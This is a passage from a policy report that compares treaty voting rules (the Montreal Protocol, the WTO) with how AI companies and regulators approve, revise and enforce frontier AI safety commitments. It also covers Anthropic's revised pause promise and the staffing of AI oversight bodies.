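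In 1990 the parties agreed to replace that condition with separate majorities of developing and other countries, according to the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. If 150 countries voted and 100 of them were developing, those 100 would make up two-thirds but would still need 26 of the other 50 to pass a proposal. China and India were then deciding whether to join, and the change let developing countries block a proposal however little they consumed.

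The parties also made it harder to loosen the original target than to tighten it. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the 50% cut would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Governments that wanted weaker controls therefore had to assemble that majority, and the cut would stand if they failed.

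The Montreal Protocol allows its parties to vote on adjustments, but they have adopted every one by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have persuaded reluctant governments to settle. But a few manufacturers made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and soon found substitutes, so the talks might have moved quickly under a different decision rule.

### Consensus at the World Trade Organization

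The WTO's 166 members have no such working alternative to consensus. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) explains that they reach consensus when no member present formally objects. A government can therefore let a decision pass by keeping quiet. Third World Network, an advocacy group, quotes a clause in the founding agreement that provides for a vote when consensus fails, but members avoid using it.

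Talks on fishing subsidies lasted more than twenty years, according to RegFollower. Governments adopted an agreement in 2022, and it took effect in September 2025 after enough of them had ratified it.

WTO members need consensus from the whole membership, including countries that don't intend to join, to add even an opt-in agreement to the WTO's legal framework. In March 2026, at a ministers' meeting in Cameroon, members failed to agree on adding an investment agreement with 129 sponsors. The United States Studies Centre's *By the numbers* reports that talks on other subjects also deadlocked, although the meeting advanced a digital trade agreement for the countries that wanted it.

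Most developing countries oppose any change to the WTO's practice of deciding by consensus, according to Third World Network. They have good reason to, since a country that breaks WTO rules can face trade penalties, and under majority voting a small country with one vote in 166 would struggle to stop a rule it disliked. Members could use lower-level procedural rules to set notice periods or treat silence by a certain date as consent. South Centre points out that such rules can't change the consensus standard itself, so a determined member could still object.

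The comparison with the ozone treaty doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because the two negotiations also differ in scope. WTO members bargain over many subjects, including farming, fishing and digital trade, and can block agreement on one to gain something on another. The ozone negotiators dealt with one problem and a short list of chemicals.

### What it costs to agree on the rules first

A group that has settled its decision rights doesn't have to argue about procedure during a crisis. The European code's chairs, for example, could publish a new draft without first asking who was allowed to write it. Such a group can also revise its text without sending every change back for approval. If agreeing on a voting rule adds six months to the first talks and saves nine months at each revision, roughly the gap in Copenhagen, the group has saved time overall by the end of the first revision.

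The first talks take longer because each party has to consider how the others might use the voting rule against it. Some parties may refuse to join, or leave after losing a vote. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits by a three-quarters majority, and in 1982 its members voted to stop commercial whaling. Norway lodged a formal objection, which exempted it, and still hunts whales. Japan left the commission in 2019.

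Majority rules are fragile when a minority cares a lot about the outcome and can easily leave, as frontier developers usually can. Developers might still let a two-thirds majority update a list of dangerous capabilities to test for, because a new test burdens them all about equally. They would be much less likely to accept majority votes on the pace of development, since companies that are behind could vote to slow down the leader.

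### Who can bind a company

When a company signs a safety commitment, outsiders often can't tell who inside the company had to approve it. The governance documents that companies publish mainly cover their own safety frameworks, with less detail on who may make commitments to others.

Chief executives also differ in formal power. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't overrule him. Sundar Pichai has no such control over Google's parent company, Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes.

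Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Changes to OpenAI's commitments under Californian and European rules follow a similar path. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, several senior staff can propose an update, and the company presents material updates to the board committee "for oversight", but the framework doesn't clearly require the committee to approve them first. The company must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update.

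A separate company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for following the European code, and its own directors oversee the risks in Europe. An American executive who makes a worldwide commitment may therefore need two boards to carry it out.

The board committee's involvement in individual safety decisions is less certain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had already reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the rules underlying these determinations, because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds.

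Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have described their procedures more briefly. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, that could approve the company's response when a model reached a warning threshold. Meta's framework of the same month let a leadership team approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. In August 2025, xAI planned to assign a "risk owner" to each main danger, such as cyberattacks. At all three companies, executives can apparently make most of these decisions without a board vote.

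### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic has set out its approval rules in more detail than most developers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors.

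Sometimes those two people can't decide alone. Anthropic may argue that releasing a risky model is acceptable because other developers' models already pose similar dangers. If its case relies heavily on that argument, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The stricter rule makes sense because almost any developer can use that argument to excuse almost any release.

The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, whose consent isn't required. The board used this procedure for the most important revision so far, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

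Anthropic had previously promised not to train or release models unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Its new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its own researchers or greatly speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one serious rival is careless, though Anthropic says it might pause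 anyway.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This is a real problem, but Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen", and it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead and whether its rivals' safeguards are strong.

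One defence is that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published on the day of the change, an Anthropic employee pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The revision also added regular risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these let Anthropic warn the public that the industry's risks are unacceptably high, even if it carries on. The reports provide useful information, but they replace part of Anthropic's earlier promise to stop.

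Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to the change. The British and South Korean governments had no clear way to object under its Seoul promise, because each signatory sets its own thresholds. California's law requires large developers to publish and justify material changes within 30 days, but they don't need anyone's permission to make them.

The same procedure can also make the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. But the board can loosen the policy as easily as tighten it, whereas the ozone negotiators made their target harder to loosen. Anthropic could do the same by requiring the Trust's consent for any change that weakens a commitment. The company would then be slower to correct a mistaken promise, a serious drawback for a policy that has gone through nine versions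 in under three years.

### The people who check

A government that wants to hold companies to their promises needs people who can read a technical report and spot what is missing. The three best-known public bodies differ widely in funding and stability.

The European Union's AI Office had 140 staff in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That would bring the total to 178, but Forkast puts it at roughly 165. Forkast may have added the 38 to the older count of "more than 125" on the European Commission's website. If the safety part of the code applies to 5 to 15 companies, 40 officials would mean roughly three to eight per company, and they also have other work.

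Finding specialists has also been difficult. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported trouble filling key posts, including the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser. The office had still attracted some strong researchers from Oxford, Google and Britain's institute.

**United States.** The administration has renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre gets $10 million a year. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the figure at about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it includes part of a government loan. It estimates that even a minimal version of the centre needs $26 million. A House bill would provide $20 million, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the right amount is closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit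 from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The centre has also lost two directors. Collin Burns left within days of his appointment in April 2026, after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned three months later. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then.

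In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, found that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference in the centre's findings, while supporters think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

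**United Kingdom.** According to the same story, the American centre's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies about $80 million a year for the AI Security Institute. The institute's published figure of £66 million a year is roughly consistent with that. It also reports having more than 100 technical staff. Its budget pays for expertise but does not give it access to models.

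Companies rarely publish the size of their policy teams. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels. That figure covers every digital subject, so it isn't directly comparable with the AI Office's 40 safety staff.

### Does a larger team get a better or faster deal?

Climate talks have the longest record of delegation sizes. In *Equity and state representations in climate negotiations* (2012), Schroeder, Boykoff and Spiers counted national delegates at the yearly UN conferences. The total rose from 757 in 1995 to 10,591 in Copenhagen in 2009. Large economies sent bigger teams over time, while many African and small island states sent smaller ones. Schroeder and her colleagues argued that this weakened the poorer countries' position, because a small team can't follow all the meetings that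 run at the same time.

Small teams can also be absent when a decision is made. At the end of COP28 in 2023, the conference president declared the main decision adopted while negotiators for 39 small island states were still outside the room, agreeing on their position. They objected afterwards, but the text did not change.

None of this proves that adding delegates changes the result. Rich countries send large teams, but their money, trade or diplomatic weight could also explain why they do better. Kaya and Schofield's *Which Countries Send More Delegates to Climate Change Conferences?* (2020) covers two decades of conferences, but it examines why delegations differ in size, not what the extra people achieve. Headcounts also leave out outside help, such as the support that non-governmental organisations give to developing countries' negotiators, which Chan's *Beyond delegation size* (2021)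 examines.

Having too few staff could slow drafting in AI negotiations. The European code's chairs warned that they hadn't had time to revise every passage. But Britain's small team prepared the Bletchley summit in under three months, so a clear mandate and an easy text can make up for a lack of people. The proposed standards authority has a more basic problem, because in September it had not yet filled its top posts.

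A government with few specialists may also rely on a draft from the other side, since correcting a text takes less expertise than writing one. Although Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of the White House accord, the president's dislike of regulation explains the accord better than a shortage of staff does. American officials had sent developers their own draft standards only two months earlier, so they could evidently write a text when they wanted to.

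The link with weak follow-up is more convincing. Someone has to read what the six companies' auditors find, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the accord. Even here, money would not fix everything, because hiring more testers would not make their findings public. The American centre stopped publishing its test results in 2026, and a June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that it was told to stop.

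The European Union's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, just as it was taking on new staff. If the office now catches more broken promises than it did before, it will be hard to tell whether the extra people or the new powers made the difference.
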